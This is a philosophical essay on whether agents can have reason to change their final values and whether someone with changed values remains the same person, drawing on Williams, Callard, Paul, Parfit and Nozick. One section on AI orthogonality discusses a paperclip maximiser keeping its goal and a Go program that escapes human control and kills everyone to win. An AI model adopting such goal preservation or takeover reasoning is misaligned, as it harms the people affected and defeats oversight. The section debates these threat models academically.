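David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A man may learn that the ice on a lake is thin, but this will keep him off it only if he wants to avoid drowning. For Hume, a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose unsuitable means. A collector who knew exactly what bus tickets were and wanted them above all else would not be making a mistake.

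In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams gives a related account of reasons. He argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already motivates them, which includes loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as well as desires. He calls such reasons *internal*. Sound deliberation also corrects factual mistakes, so a man who wants gin has no reason to drink a glass of petrol that he mistakes for gin. An *external* reason would apply to people whatever motivated them, and Williams doubts that there are any. He takes an example from Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors did, though Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family is wrong unless something Owen cares about could lead him to want to enlist.

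On this account, a reason to adopt a wholly new final value looks impossible. If Owen comes to favour soldiering because he wants his father's respect, he values it only as a means. If nothing he cares about leads him there, he has no reason to value it at all. Williams does leave the possibility open, because he counts imagination as part of deliberation and allows that it can create new desires. Owen might vividly picture the comradeship of a regiment and find that he wants it for its own sake. We would then have to ask whether he learned something by picturing it or whether picturing it merely caused the desire, as a drug might, and Williams accepts that what counts as deliberation has no sharp boundary.

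Decision theory doesn't settle the matter either, because it has a standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence but none for revising utilities. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the philosopher Olav Vassend, who finds this puzzling because nothing in the formal theory forbids such a rule.

### Learning to love music

Agnes Callard thinks people often work their way towards values they don't yet have, which she calls *aspiration*. Her main example is a student who wants to learn to love classical music. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) describes how the student works for her teacher's approval, arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't back out and see a film, and pinches herself to stay awake. Someone who loved music would need none of this, but the student suspects she is missing something in the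 music.

Callard has to answer a dilemma that she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the student's new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out the implications of what she already valued. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or through somebody else's influence, and she can't take credit for it. Suppose she used to hate music but realised that loving it would make her marriage happier. If she gave up the hatred rather than the marriage because she cared more about the marriage, her old values had already determined her choice. If nothing determined it, her choice was arbitrary.

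Callard agrees that the new value must be both connected to the student's earlier self and really new. She argues that these requirements conflict only if we assume that the old values have to justify the new one. In aspiration, the justification runs the other way. The student's later love of music is the standard by which her present efforts succeed or fail, and she treats her present grasp of music as a defective version of it. She doesn't have the value yet, but she already grasps part of it, and this gives her a reason to seek it. Callard calls this a *proleptic*, or anticipatory, reason. The student understands part of the reason now and will fully understand the rest only when she loves music. Her present inkling gets her to the concert, so nothing in the future has to cause anything in the past.

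Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, concludes that such reasons aren't internal, because learning to value something new can't consist in satisfying the values one already has. A defender of Williams could reply that the inkling is already part of what motivates the student. Callard would say that the student's existing desires are too easily satisfied. She could satisfy a desire for her teacher's approval by faking enthusiasm, for example, but she would still think she had failed. The defender could then say that she also wants to appreciate music properly, whatever that turns out to involve. Bostrom's trader similarly wanted to become compassionate, though he had a clearer idea of what he wanted.

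Callard would object that the student can't be sure she wants to love music until she does. But people can want things they are unsure about, so the defender seems able to explain why the student takes the class. Many students also enjoy some of the music from the start. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* criticizes *Aspiration*, the book in which Callard sets out the theory, for depicting people who have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire for them. Still, the student's old values don't imply that Schubert is worth loving for his own sake. So even if her reason for taking the class is internal, it can lead her to a final value she couldn't have derived from her old ones.

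It is less clear why her later self should have any authority. A young man joining a cult also pinches himself to stay awake through the sermons, looks up to older members and regards his present faith as a poor version of theirs. If he succeeds, he will approve of having joined. Callard considers the suggestion that the value of music, rather than her later self, guides the student. She answers that pinching oneself counts as a response to that value only because it leads to a fuller response. This explains how the pinching is connected to music, but not why loving music would be an improvement.

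### Choices that change the standard

The student can stop if the classes disappoint her. Other choices are harder to undo, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of them can't be rational in the usual way. Her best-known example is having a first child:

1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a woman has to compare the value of her life with a child and her life without one.
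2. That value depends largely on what each life would be like for her.
3. She can't know what having her own child is like until she has one.
4. The experience may also change what she cares about, and she can't foresee how.
5. So she can't make the comparison before she chooses.

Even if she could predict the change in her values, the fourth step would leave her with a problem. Suppose she would value the two lives as follows:

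| | By her present values | By the values she would have as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 6 | 2 |
| A child | 4 | 9 |

If she has no child, she keeps her present values and thinks she chose well, because 6 is more than 4. If she has one, she also thinks she chose well, because 9 is more than 2. She therefore can't use her later satisfaction to judge which choice was better. Current-value evaluation favours having no child, but Paul argues that she can't fill in the table with any confidence. Paul suggests that she could ask instead whether she wants to discover what life as a parent is like and who she would become. A wish to discover this would be a preference she has now, so it could give her a reason to choose a life whose value she can't estimate.

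Callard has a reply to the third step, which Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book. Before people decide to become parents, they spend time with children, imagine being parents and try to find out what it involves, so the decision is one moment in a longer process. By the time they decide, they may already have begun to acquire a parent's values.

On this reply, the woman's ignorance is a matter of degree, which seems right. But she remains partly ignorant, because looking after a nephew for a weekend may reveal little about loving her own child for twenty years. The preparation can also change her. If a year of babysitting makes her want a child, we can ask the same question about her decision to spend the year babysitting.

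Paul's argument also applies only to agents that care what their lives feel like. A clip maker deciding whether to adopt a new goal needs to know how many clips would result, but not what having the goal would be like. Gandhi can refuse the murder pill without knowing how it feels to want to kill. Paul shows that some people can't tell whether they have good reason to change, but not that there can never be such a reason.

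### Finding out what you valued all along

Perhaps the student's values don't change and she only finds out more about them. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an evening at the opera is worth 10 to her and a 70 per cent chance that it is worth nothing. A film is worth 5. The opera's expected value is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so if she has only one evening, she should see the film. If she has more, she could try the opera once and go back only if she finds that she values it. The trial is worth 2 less than a film on average. But it also gives her a 30 per cent chance of gaining 5 over a film on each later evening, an expected gain of 1.5 per evening. With two later evenings the expected gain is 3, which is more than the 2 she gives up, so the trial is worth making.

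Her reason is ordinary, because she judges everything by her current values and isn't certain what they favour. A rational agent that never changed its final values could explore in the same way.

We can test this description by looking at what she expects to happen. As with the weather forecast, someone who is merely learning shouldn't be able to predict which way her estimate will move. Suppose the student knows that nearly everyone who takes a course in opera ends up valuing an evening of it at 10. If she thinks the course reveals what people like her already valued, she should value the opera at nearly 10 today. If she still values it at 3, she must think the course changes what people value.

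We can also imagine two copies of the student who hear the same operas in a different order. If they are discovering a value they both had from the start, they should end up agreeing. If one becomes devoted to Wagner and the other can't bear him, the order helped form their tastes. But agreement wouldn't prove that they had discovered anything, because two people who take the same drug may also end up alike.

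In *Premise one*, part of a series of essays on value change, Ammann (2023) uses a similar idea against the claim that children already have their adult values in latent form. A child who thinks all violence is atrocious might grow up to be a pacifist, or might instead decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. If we call the child a latent pacifist or a latent defender of the state only after seeing the outcome, we have just relabelled the outcome. The claim would explain something if we could use it to predict which view the child would adopt, regardless of the child's later experiences.

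Ammann makes the same complaint about appeals to a deeper value. We can say that Garry, who has learned to appreciate poetry, only ever wanted pleasure, but we can't predict from this whether he will also come to like jazz. If he dropped poetry as soon as something else gave him more pleasure, that would be some evidence that pleasure was all he wanted.

### Values for situations nobody foresaw

Ammann's main argument that people's values really change is that they keep encountering situations they have never considered. People have limited minds and don't start life knowing everything they might encounter. Reliable contraception, for example, raised questions about sex, marriage and the position of women that earlier generations hadn't had to face in that form. Ammann argues that nobody can have a view about something they can't yet represent, so an agent with a limited mind has to form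 new values to cope with an open-ended world.

But a general value can cover cases that nobody imagined. Someone who opposes suffering for its own sake will oppose the suffering of a newly discovered animal once they learn that it suffers. The clip maker can value paperclips made of an alloy that nobody has invented yet. The argument works where the agent's existing values don't settle the new case, as the villager's idea of mercy didn't settle whether cats count. This is probably common for people, since their values are mostly vaguer than the clip maker's.

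Ammann distinguishes three ways values can change. In *replacement*, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue, as when Anna changes her view of animals' moral standing and stops eating meat. In *development*, someone adds a value and keeps the rest, as when Bob comes to value compassion as well as courage. In *refinement*, an existing value becomes more detailed. For example, Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

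The preservation argument is stronger against some of these changes than others. If Clara's old idea of honesty didn't cover misleading truths, refining it takes nothing away from what she valued. Development can conflict with Bob's old values even though he gives none of them up, because compassion may take time and energy away from courage, as checkers would from chess for Omohundro's robot. So unless Bob's old values favoured adding compassion, they give him some reason to resist it.

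Even when an agent's values leave a question open, Ammann's argument gives the agent a reason to form some view, but not a reason to form one view over another. Clara could have refined her idea of honesty differently, perhaps by deciding that white lies are acceptable. Ammann treats the fact that a change could have gone differently as a mark of real change. But if nothing in Clara's old values favoured the view she formed, we still need to explain why she had a good reason to form it.

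### Would a reflective machine question its goal?

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that an artificial agent with a general understanding of the world could rationally revise its final goal. He calls an agent *fully autonomous* if it can decide for itself what its goal will be.

One of Totschnig's arguments is that an agent understands its goal through its picture of the world, so its understanding of the goal may change as it learns. He borrows an example from Steve Petersen, in which a machine that makes paperclips has used up all the paper and all the people who might have used the clips. If a piece of bent wire doesn't count as a paperclip when nobody can ever use it as one, the machine has a reason to stop before it gets that far. Petersen suggested that designers might avoid the problem by specifying the alloy and shape precisely. Totschnig replies that even scientists'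 definition of the metre uses terms such as "light" and "vacuum", whose meanings depend on physical theory. If the theory turned out to be confused, the agent would have to reinterpret its goal, as we would if someone asked us to collect phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist.

This is refinement in Ammann's sense, and it could greatly change what the machine does. But it gives the machine no reason to care about anything other than paperclips, however the machine comes to understand them.

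Totschnig also argues that a generally intelligent agent would know that it has reason to pursue a goal only if the goal serves some value, and so would drop a goal that served none. He thinks it would change its original goal once it found values, whether they come from the objective world, from reason, from its evolution or from its own will. But by definition a final goal doesn't serve any further value. And if values come from the agent's own will, an agent whose original goal is to make paperclips may find that this is what it wants, and so keep that goal.

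The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. She agrees that machines may change their goals, but mainly because they won't be perfect maximisers. No machine has a perfect model of the world, so one might alter its utility function by accident. She also doubts that full autonomy requires a change of final goal. A machine whose final goal is to serve humanity might make paperclips until there are enough and then make something else. Only its instrumental values would change, but she sees no obvious reason to deny that it is fully autonomous. A machine that altered its final goal by accident would have a new final value but no reason for adopting it.

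Müller and Cannon argue that a machine intelligent enough to escape human control would also be able to question its goal. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. Writers who fear such machines assume that it could work out that bribing its opponent, or killing everyone, would help it win, but that it would never conclude that killing everyone is bad or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary. People can reconsider what they are doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win so that they both enjoy the game.

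Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the Go program could certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, but that doesn't mean it would accept the claim. For example, greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad when it doesn't affect the number of wins. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the program can agree that killing everyone is bad and not care.

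The same thing happens when a clip maker asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard of "better", and the one it has is the number of clips. So it can reflect on its goal and still decide to keep it. The adult playing chess isn't a counterexample, since she probably cared about the child's enjoyment all along. Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any.

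The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. This only redescribes the change, unless we could have found that condition in the machine beforehand. Häggström concedes that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he was defending.

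### Which answers need objective truths about value?

The clip maker's reflection might end differently if some goals are better than others regardless of what anyone wants. Häggström argues that this would change its behaviour only if there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them makes the agent act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but accepts that if it holds, most of his argument fails.

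His three conditions are for predicting that a machine will change its goal, but having a good reason to change requires less. If ecosystems are worth preserving regardless of what anyone wants, and the clip maker could discover this, perhaps it has a reason to care about them even if the discovery doesn't motivate it. This would be an external reason, so Williams would deny that it exists. If nothing is valuable regardless of what anyone wants, Totschnig's claim that the machine should drop a goal that serves no value is much weaker.

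The other answers depend less, or not at all, on objective truths. The student trying out the opera is looking for a fact about herself. Paul's prospective mother can want to discover a new way of living whether or not it is objectively better. Clara can make her idea of honesty more precise without assuming that there is one correct version, although she would need a further standard to show that hers is better than the alternatives.

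Callard thinks it matters little whether we describe the music student as guided by her later self or by the value of music, but I think it matters a good deal when we compare her with the young man who joins the cult. If music is worth loving and the cult's way of life isn't worth living, whatever anyone thinks, then she has a good reason to carry on and he doesn't. If there are no such truths, we can still object that the cult lied to him or that he will lose friends he cares about, but those objections appeal to his beliefs and his earlier values. A recruit who knew all the facts and had nothing he cared about to lose would then have as good a reason to continue as the student does.

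## Is someone who remembers being you, but has other values, still you?

A nurse named Daniel, who cares about his patients, his sister and the local orchestra, joins a cult and comes to care only about the cult. He still remembers his old life perfectly, so he is an altered successor, someone who remembers being the earlier person but has different values. Whether or not he had a good reason to change, we can ask whether he is still the man who joined. His sister may say that she has lost her brother, but on most philosophical theories of when a later person is numerically identical to an earlier one, Daniel is still her brother.

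### Locke's memory criterion and Reid's officer

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains, John Locke argued in 1694 that you are the same person as anyone your consciousness extends back to. Most readers take this to mean anyone whose thoughts and experiences you remember, even if your body or soul has changed. Daniel remembers his first day on the ward, so on this view he is the person who lived through it, whatever he now thinks of nursing. Locke was partly concerned with who should be held responsible for past actions. If Daniel once stole drugs from the hospital and remembers doing so, then for Locke he is the thief, even if he would never steal now.

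Thomas Reid objected to Locke's account with a story about an officer. A boy of ten steals apples. At forty he captures an enemy flag, and he still remembers stealing the apples. At eighty he is a retired general who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the apples. On Locke's account, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

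The usual fix is to require only a chain of memories. The general is the boy because he remembers what the officer did, and the officer remembered what the boy did. Under this weaker requirement, Daniel would still be the same man even if he later forgot his childhood.

Joseph Butler had a different objection, that memory presupposes identity. You can remember only your own experiences, so if we say that Daniel remembers being a nurse, we already assume he was the nurse. The forum commenter's description of a successor that remembers being me has the same problem. Later philosophers answered Butler by defining *quasi-memory*. You have a quasi-memory of an experience if you seem to remember it, somebody did have it, and it caused your apparent memory in the right way. We can then say that Daniel has quasi-memories of the nurse's experiences and leave open whether he is the nurse. A single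 quasi-memory wouldn't be enough to make him the nurse, just as you wouldn't become someone else if a surgeon gave you their memory of walking in Antarctica.

### Parfit's overlapping chains

Parfit (1984) builds his chains from more than memories. He counts a *direct connection* between an experience and a later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between a belief, desire or other mental feature and its continuation on a later day. Values are among these features, so losing them can affect identity in a way that it couldn't for Locke. His account has four parts:

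1. *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of direct connections. It comes in degrees.
2. Two people on successive days are *strongly connected* if they have at least half as many direct connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next.
3. *Psychological continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.
4. A later person is the same as an earlier one if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with the earlier person.

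The last clause of the fourth part is the *no-branching condition*. Parfit needs chains for the same reason that Locke's defenders do. You are strongly connected to who you were yesterday, and yesterday you were strongly connected to who you were the day before, but you aren't strongly connected to who you were twenty years ago.

Suppose Daniel keeps 1,000 direct connections over an ordinary night: 600 memories, 300 skills and 100 values. One night the cult gives him a drug that replaces all his values and nothing else. He keeps 900 of the 1,000 connections, so he is strongly connected to the man who went to bed.

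But Parfit adds in a note that he would give more weight to connections that differ from person to person than to those many people share, such as remembering how to speak English. If each skill therefore counts for a tenth as much as a memory, the result depends on how much each value counts.

| Weight of each memory, skill and value | Total on an ordinary night | Total after the drug | Share kept | Strongly connected? |
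|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | Yes |
| 1, 0.1, 1 | 730 | 630 | 86% | Yes |
| 1, 0.1, 5 | 1,130 | 630 | 56% | Yes |
| 1, 0.1, 10 | 1,630 | 630 | 39% | No |

With skills at a tenth, Daniel drops below half once a value counts for more than 6.3 memories.

Parfit's preference for distinctive connections doesn't settle whether values should count for that much. Many people share Daniel's wish for the sick to recover, but nobody else remembers his first day on the ward. Counting connections is also fairly arbitrary, because his devotion to nursing could count as one connection or as hundreds, one for each patient. The drug could hardly remove his values alone, because if he stopped caring about nursing, he would also lose his intention to train as a midwife and his hopes for particular patients.

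Parfit said he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character. This suggests that he thought character mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show that he would cease to exist if he lost his, because people can prefer one injury to another even when they expect to survive both.

### Why the speed of the change can matter

Suppose a value does count for ten memories, so the drug breaks the chain. The cult could instead replace ten of Daniel's 100 values every night. He would lose 100 of his 1,630 points each night and keep 94 per cent. After ten nights he would have none of his old values, just as if he had taken the drug. But he would have stayed strongly connected from each day to the next, so he would still be Daniel.

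The difference between these two men, who have the same memories and the same values, may seem less strange if we compare them to ships. Parfit describes a wooden ship that gets new planks from time to time until, after fifty years, it has none of its original wood. It is still the same ship. If the owner had instead burned it and built an exact copy the next day, most people would say the copy was a different ship.

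Most people's values change slowly, so on Parfit's criterion most changes of value don't threaten identity. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* mentions a related advantage of continuity. People often change their characters on purpose, and it would be odd if succeeding gave them less reason to care about their futures.

The cause of the change may also matter. The narrow version of Parfit's criterion requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause. A radical change of character can preserve continuity if it comes from growing older, experience or deliberate effort, but not if it is unwanted and comes from tampering with the brain. So a sermon that converted Daniel in an hour might preserve his continuity of character, while the drug would break it. Even then, he would keep his memories, and whether he was the same man would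 still depend on how much weight memory and character each get. Parfit prefers wider versions that accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all.

He also doesn't think the line at one half marks anything deep. Parfit (1973) had already written that identity is all or nothing in its logic but has degrees in its nature. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines a surgeon with a row of switches, each of which replaces a few of a man's memories and traits with Napoleon's. The man would clearly survive the first switch, but nothing of his mind would be left if the surgeon flipped them all. Parfit thinks that somewhere in between, the question whether the man survives has no answer, and that someone who knew which connections remained would know everything there was to know. If he is right, we don't need to find out whether Daniel survives at 49 per cent.

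### Williams and the fear of pain

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, questions whether any of these connections are needed. He begins with a case that seems to support them. Two men, A and B, enter a machine that gives each body the other man's memories and character. Afterwards the experimenter will give $100,000 to one of the resulting people and torture the other. Before they go in, each man chooses, selfishly, which body should get the money. Suppose A chooses B's body and the experimenter does as he asks. The person in B's body will remember making that choice and will be glad he did. A and B seem to have swapped bodies, and A seems to have been right to choose the body that would have his memories and character.

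Williams then tells one side of the story again. Someone tells you he is going to torture you tomorrow. He adds that he will first make you forget this warning, remove all your other memories, change your character, and give you memories that fit somebody else's life. None of this seems a reason to stop being afraid. You might go mad and believe you were George IV, but you could still be in agony.

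To show that no detail of the swap makes the difference, Williams goes through it in six steps, with torture at the end of each:

1. A loses his memories.
2. His character changes as well.
3. He acquires false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. His new memories and character fit B.
5. They come from B's brain, though B is unaffected.
6. B also receives A's memories and character.

A has reason to be afraid at the first step, and it is hard to see which later step would remove that reason. The final step changes only what happens to B.

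Daniel's drug changes his values but leaves his memories intact. If you should fear tomorrow's pain even when you will lose your memories and character before it comes, then you should surely fear it when you will lose only your values.

But Williams chose pain because it depends so little on what one believes or cares about. A man who is terrified of heights and learns that he will be on a mountain tomorrow has less reason to worry if his phobia will be gone by then. Many of Daniel's hopes and fears are like this. He may dread a month away from his patients, but after taking the drug he won't miss them. He can still be horrified by the change itself. Williams thinks that people would reasonably fear both the torture and what will happen to their minds before it. So Daniel can expect to feel the cult member's toothache without looking forward to the cult member's triumphs.

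Williams's two descriptions of the machine support opposite conclusions, and he admits that he doesn't know which choice would be wise. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, focuses on Williams's observation that the case favours bodily continuity when we imagine it from the inside, and psychological continuity when we imagine it from the outside. The machine also moves memories and character together, so even someone who thinks that A ends up in B's body can't tell whether this is because his memories moved or because his values did.

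Parfit replies by extending the series. Suppose the surgeon gradually replaces the victim's cells as well as his memories, until the result is a copy of Greta Garbo made from new matter. Nobody would say the victim was still there at the end. Either one tiny step kills him, though nobody could ever discover which, or in some of the middle cases there is no answer to whether he is still there. Parfit finds the second option easier to believe. Williams had already objected that the victim couldn't use such an answer, because he can expect to feel tomorrow's agony or not to feel it, but he can't expect to be partly the person who feels it.

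### Bodies and animals

If the fear of pain follows the body, that may be because we are our bodies, or parts of them. On the *physical criterion*, you survive as long as exactly one living person has enough of your brain. On *animalism*, which Eric Olson defends, you are a human organism and last as long as its biological life continues. Values make no difference on either view. The drug leaves Daniel's brain in place and his body alive, so he is the man who wakes up. Animalists add that he was once a fetus and could end up in a permanent vegetative state, with no values at all in either condition.

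Cerebrum transplants are a problem for animalism. Suppose surgeons move Daniel's cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports his memories and character, into another living body and keep his original body alive without it. The person who wakes up remembers Daniel's life and loves Daniel's sister. Yet animalists have to say that Daniel is still the original body, which is now unconscious.

Many of them reply that identity isn't always what we should care about. The recipient may have the relation to Daniel that matters for self-concern, even though he isn't Daniel. This reply makes their view easier to accept, but less useful to someone facing a change of values. If Daniel learns before he joins that the future cult member will be the same animal, he still doesn't know whether to care about that future person as he cares about himself.

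### When there are two successors

The forum commenter felt that several uploads could all belong with the original person, even after their experiences had diverged. Parfit imagines a similar case in which he is one of three identical triplets and his body is dying. Surgeons put half of his brain into each of his brothers' bodies. People have survived with one hemisphere, and Parfit supposes that either half of his brain could support his whole mental life. Both resulting people remember being him and have his character.

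The original person can't be only one of the two survivors, because nothing favours one over the other. It is also hard to see how he could be both, since they are two people who might play tennis years later without recognising each other. But he would have survived if only one half of the operation had worked, so, Parfit argues, it seems wrong to say that he dies because both halves did.

The no-branching condition implies that he is neither of them. It also implies that if Daniel's body is destroyed and two uploads wake up with all his memories and values, neither upload is Daniel. But the cult member, who has none of Daniel's values, is Daniel unless we give values a great deal of weight. As claims about numerical identity, the commenter's intuitions are nearly the opposite of what Parfit's criterion implies.

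Parfit argued in 1976 that identity isn't what matters, because his relation to each of the two people isn't identity but contains everything he would have in ordinary survival. He thinks this relation can't become worthless just because he has the same relation to someone else. In his view, what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause.

David Lewis tried to avoid this conclusion. On his account, there were two people from the start, who shared one body and mind until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Each upload could then correctly say that it existed before the operation. But we would have to count two people in Daniel's bed the night before, and that number would depend on what somebody did the next day.

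Dividing might still have drawbacks. For example, two people can't both be somebody's only husband. The uploads would also grow less like Daniel over time. Parfit imagines creatures that reproduce by splitting in two, with both halves inheriting the original's mind. The fiftieth in line is psychologically continuous with the first but may have no distinctive direct connection to her, because memories fade and characters change. If the uploads kept dividing but never changed their values, those values might eventually be their only remaining distinctive connections to Daniel.

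If Parfit is right about what matters, Daniel should ask how much of it would survive the drug, as well as whether he would. Parfit thinks how much your relation to a later person is worth to you depends on how closely you are connected and on what you think of that person's features. He imagines that only socialism and Wagner's music give his life meaning, and that he is about to fuse with a Conservative who hates Wagner. Their opposing traits will cancel out, leaving a tone-deaf floating voter. He says this might be nearly as bad as death. But if hypnosis rid him of his laziness, his fear of flying and some wretched memories, he might welcome the result even though he had lost many connections to his earlier self.

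In current-value evaluation, Daniel judges the drug by the values he has before taking it. If he despises the cult, he can regard the drug as nearly as bad as death, even if he will be the one who wakes up. If he has always longed for faith, he might think it better than ordinary survival, though he would lose just as many psychological connections.

### When one has the memories and the other has the values

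Robert Nozick tried to answer questions about identity by comparing the later people who might be you. Barrette (2008) explains his theory in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*. A later person is a *continuer* of an earlier one if the later person's properties grow out of the earlier person's. Your closest continuer is you, as long as it is close enough. What counts as close depends on what the person in question cares about. If two continuers tie for closest, neither is closer than the other, so neither is you.

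Suppose that a machine destroys Daniel's body and creates two people. Mark has Daniel's memories and skills but the cult's values. Val has Daniel's old values but none of his memories or skills. (Val loves Daniel's sister, so he has to know something about her, but we can suppose that he read it in a file.)

| View | Who is Daniel? |
|---|---|
| Locke's memory criterion | Mark |
| Parfit's criterion, if a value counts for one memory | Mark, with 86% of the connections |
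| Parfit's criterion, if a value counts for ten memories | Val, with 61% of the connections |
| Physical criterion and animalism | Neither, since both bodies are new |
| Nozick's closest-continuer view | Mark if Daniel's memories count for more, Val if his values do |

If either man had Daniel's living brain and body instead, the physical criterion and animalism would pick him out, whatever he remembered or valued.

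Mark and Val divide Daniel's connections between them, so they can't both have more than half. But if a value counted as much as 6.3 memories, each would have exactly half. Both would then be strongly connected to Daniel, and the no-branching condition would imply that neither was him. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in the weights could decide whether he survives. Parfit can say that it decides only what we call Mark and Val. Daniel's relation to each of them contains part of what matters.

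Another problem with Nozick's view is that it makes a person's identity depend on who else exists. Suppose Daniel's values count for more than his memories, so that Val is Daniel. If the machine had created only Mark, Mark would have been the closest continuer and, if close enough, would have been Daniel. So whether Mark is Daniel depends on whether Val exists, even if Val is on the other side of the world. Williams had objected to this kind of reasoning eleven years before Nozick published his theory. Lawyers may reasonably award a property to whoever has the best claim, but a man who fears pain in a certain body can't reasonably stop fearing it because a better candidate has turned up elsewhere. The no-branching condition has the same consequence, but this matters less to Parfit because he doesn't think we should base our fears on identity.

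It is also unclear whose concerns should determine closeness. Barrette takes Nozick to mean the concerns of the later person, who decides which past to count as his own and may have different concerns from the earlier person. Barrette imagines a Jewish man under the Nazis who can save his family only by passing as a Nazi. He can't lie convincingly, so he makes himself into a real one. Barrette thinks Nozick's theory seems to make the man the same person however much he changes, because his new concerns set a new standard of closeness.

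Barrette proposes that a radical change preserves identity to the extent that the change is valuable. But this makes it hard to explain how people become worse. When we blame an official for becoming corrupt, we assume that he is the same man who used to be honest. We could use Daniel's earlier concerns as the standard instead. Then Val would be Daniel if Daniel cared more about his patients than about remembering them. But Mark, who remembers all of them, could fairly ask why the concerns he has now shouldn't count.

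## Could shared values, rather than memories, make a later agent the same one?

One answer to Mark is that people can say in advance which concerns they couldn't lose and still be themselves. A young man does this in Parfit's example of the Nineteenth Century Russian, the source of Hedden's nobleman. He will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking her to revoke the document is only his "corrupted later self".

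The ideals do fade. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

Most of us think that people in their right minds can always release someone from a promise made to them. Parfit gives the analogy of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The wife could refuse her husband if something had clouded his judgement, for example if he had made her promise never to give him cigarettes and was now begging for one. But Parfit supposes that his mind is clear, so she can believe that he has no power to release her only if she thinks that he is, in some sense, not the man she promised. She does think so. She loves the young man she married, and would feel she was betraying him if she gave in to the middle-aged one.

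Parfit finds her belief defensible. He thinks she may describe her husband's life more accurately by dividing it between two selves, much as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union. But he doesn't conclude that the young man and the husband are numerically different people. If the ideals faded slowly, unbroken psychological continuity links them, which makes them one person by Parfit's own criterion. A "self" in his sense is a stretch of a life with strong psychological connections inside it, and one person can have several. When he first told the story, in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he wrote that his view of identity makes claims like the wife's more plausible but doesn't entail them. We choose when to speak of a new self, and people can abuse that choice, as a bank robber would by blaming this morning's robbery on a past self.

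In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) works out what would follow if the young man really did cease to exist when he lost his ideals. If the heir is someone else, the young man has signed away land that would never be his. The document gives his wife the power to revoke it, but her marriage vows lapse when her husband dies, so the loss of his ideals would make her a widow. She too is perhaps twenty years older by then, and may no longer be the woman who promised. Better legal drafting could probably fix most of these problems. Beck's more serious point is that the husband still has many of his old memories, traits and projects, and that his wife made her promise to the whole young man, not just to the socialist in him.

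### Why values might outweigh everything else

Anyone who agrees with the young man has to explain why losing his ideals should matter more than everything he kept. One way is to argue that memories matter very little. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), a dissertation chapter on personal identity, imagines a timid, apolitical man who acquires Winston Churchill's memories of giving speeches and directing a war. He would draw his own lessons from them and have his own feelings about them, so they would add to his mind without making him Churchill. The chapter ranks memory lowest among the connections between earlier and later stages of a person. If that is right, a value could easily count for more than 6.3 memories, which was enough to cut Daniel off from the man who wakes up after the drug.

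The comparison with Daniel isn't quite fair, though, because the timid man lacks both Churchill's aims and his courage, and already has a life of his own that the new memories don't belong to. After the drug, Daniel has no other past that could make him somebody else.

Frankfurt gives a more direct reason for putting values first. In *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, he discusses actions that are wholly voluntary even though the person has no real alternative. A mother may be tempted to abandon her child, with nobody stopping her, but find that she can't bring herself to do it. Frankfurt calls this *volitional necessity*. The mother differs from his unwilling addict because she sides with the love that constrains her. In Frankfurt's view, this constraint keeps her from betraying herself, rather than from violating her duty.

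This helps with the problem of counting values. Daniel had 100 of them in the earlier example, but he could probably have given up the orchestra without much regret. If nothing could have made him abandon his sister, then his love for her is core to who he is in a way that his love of the orchestra isn't.

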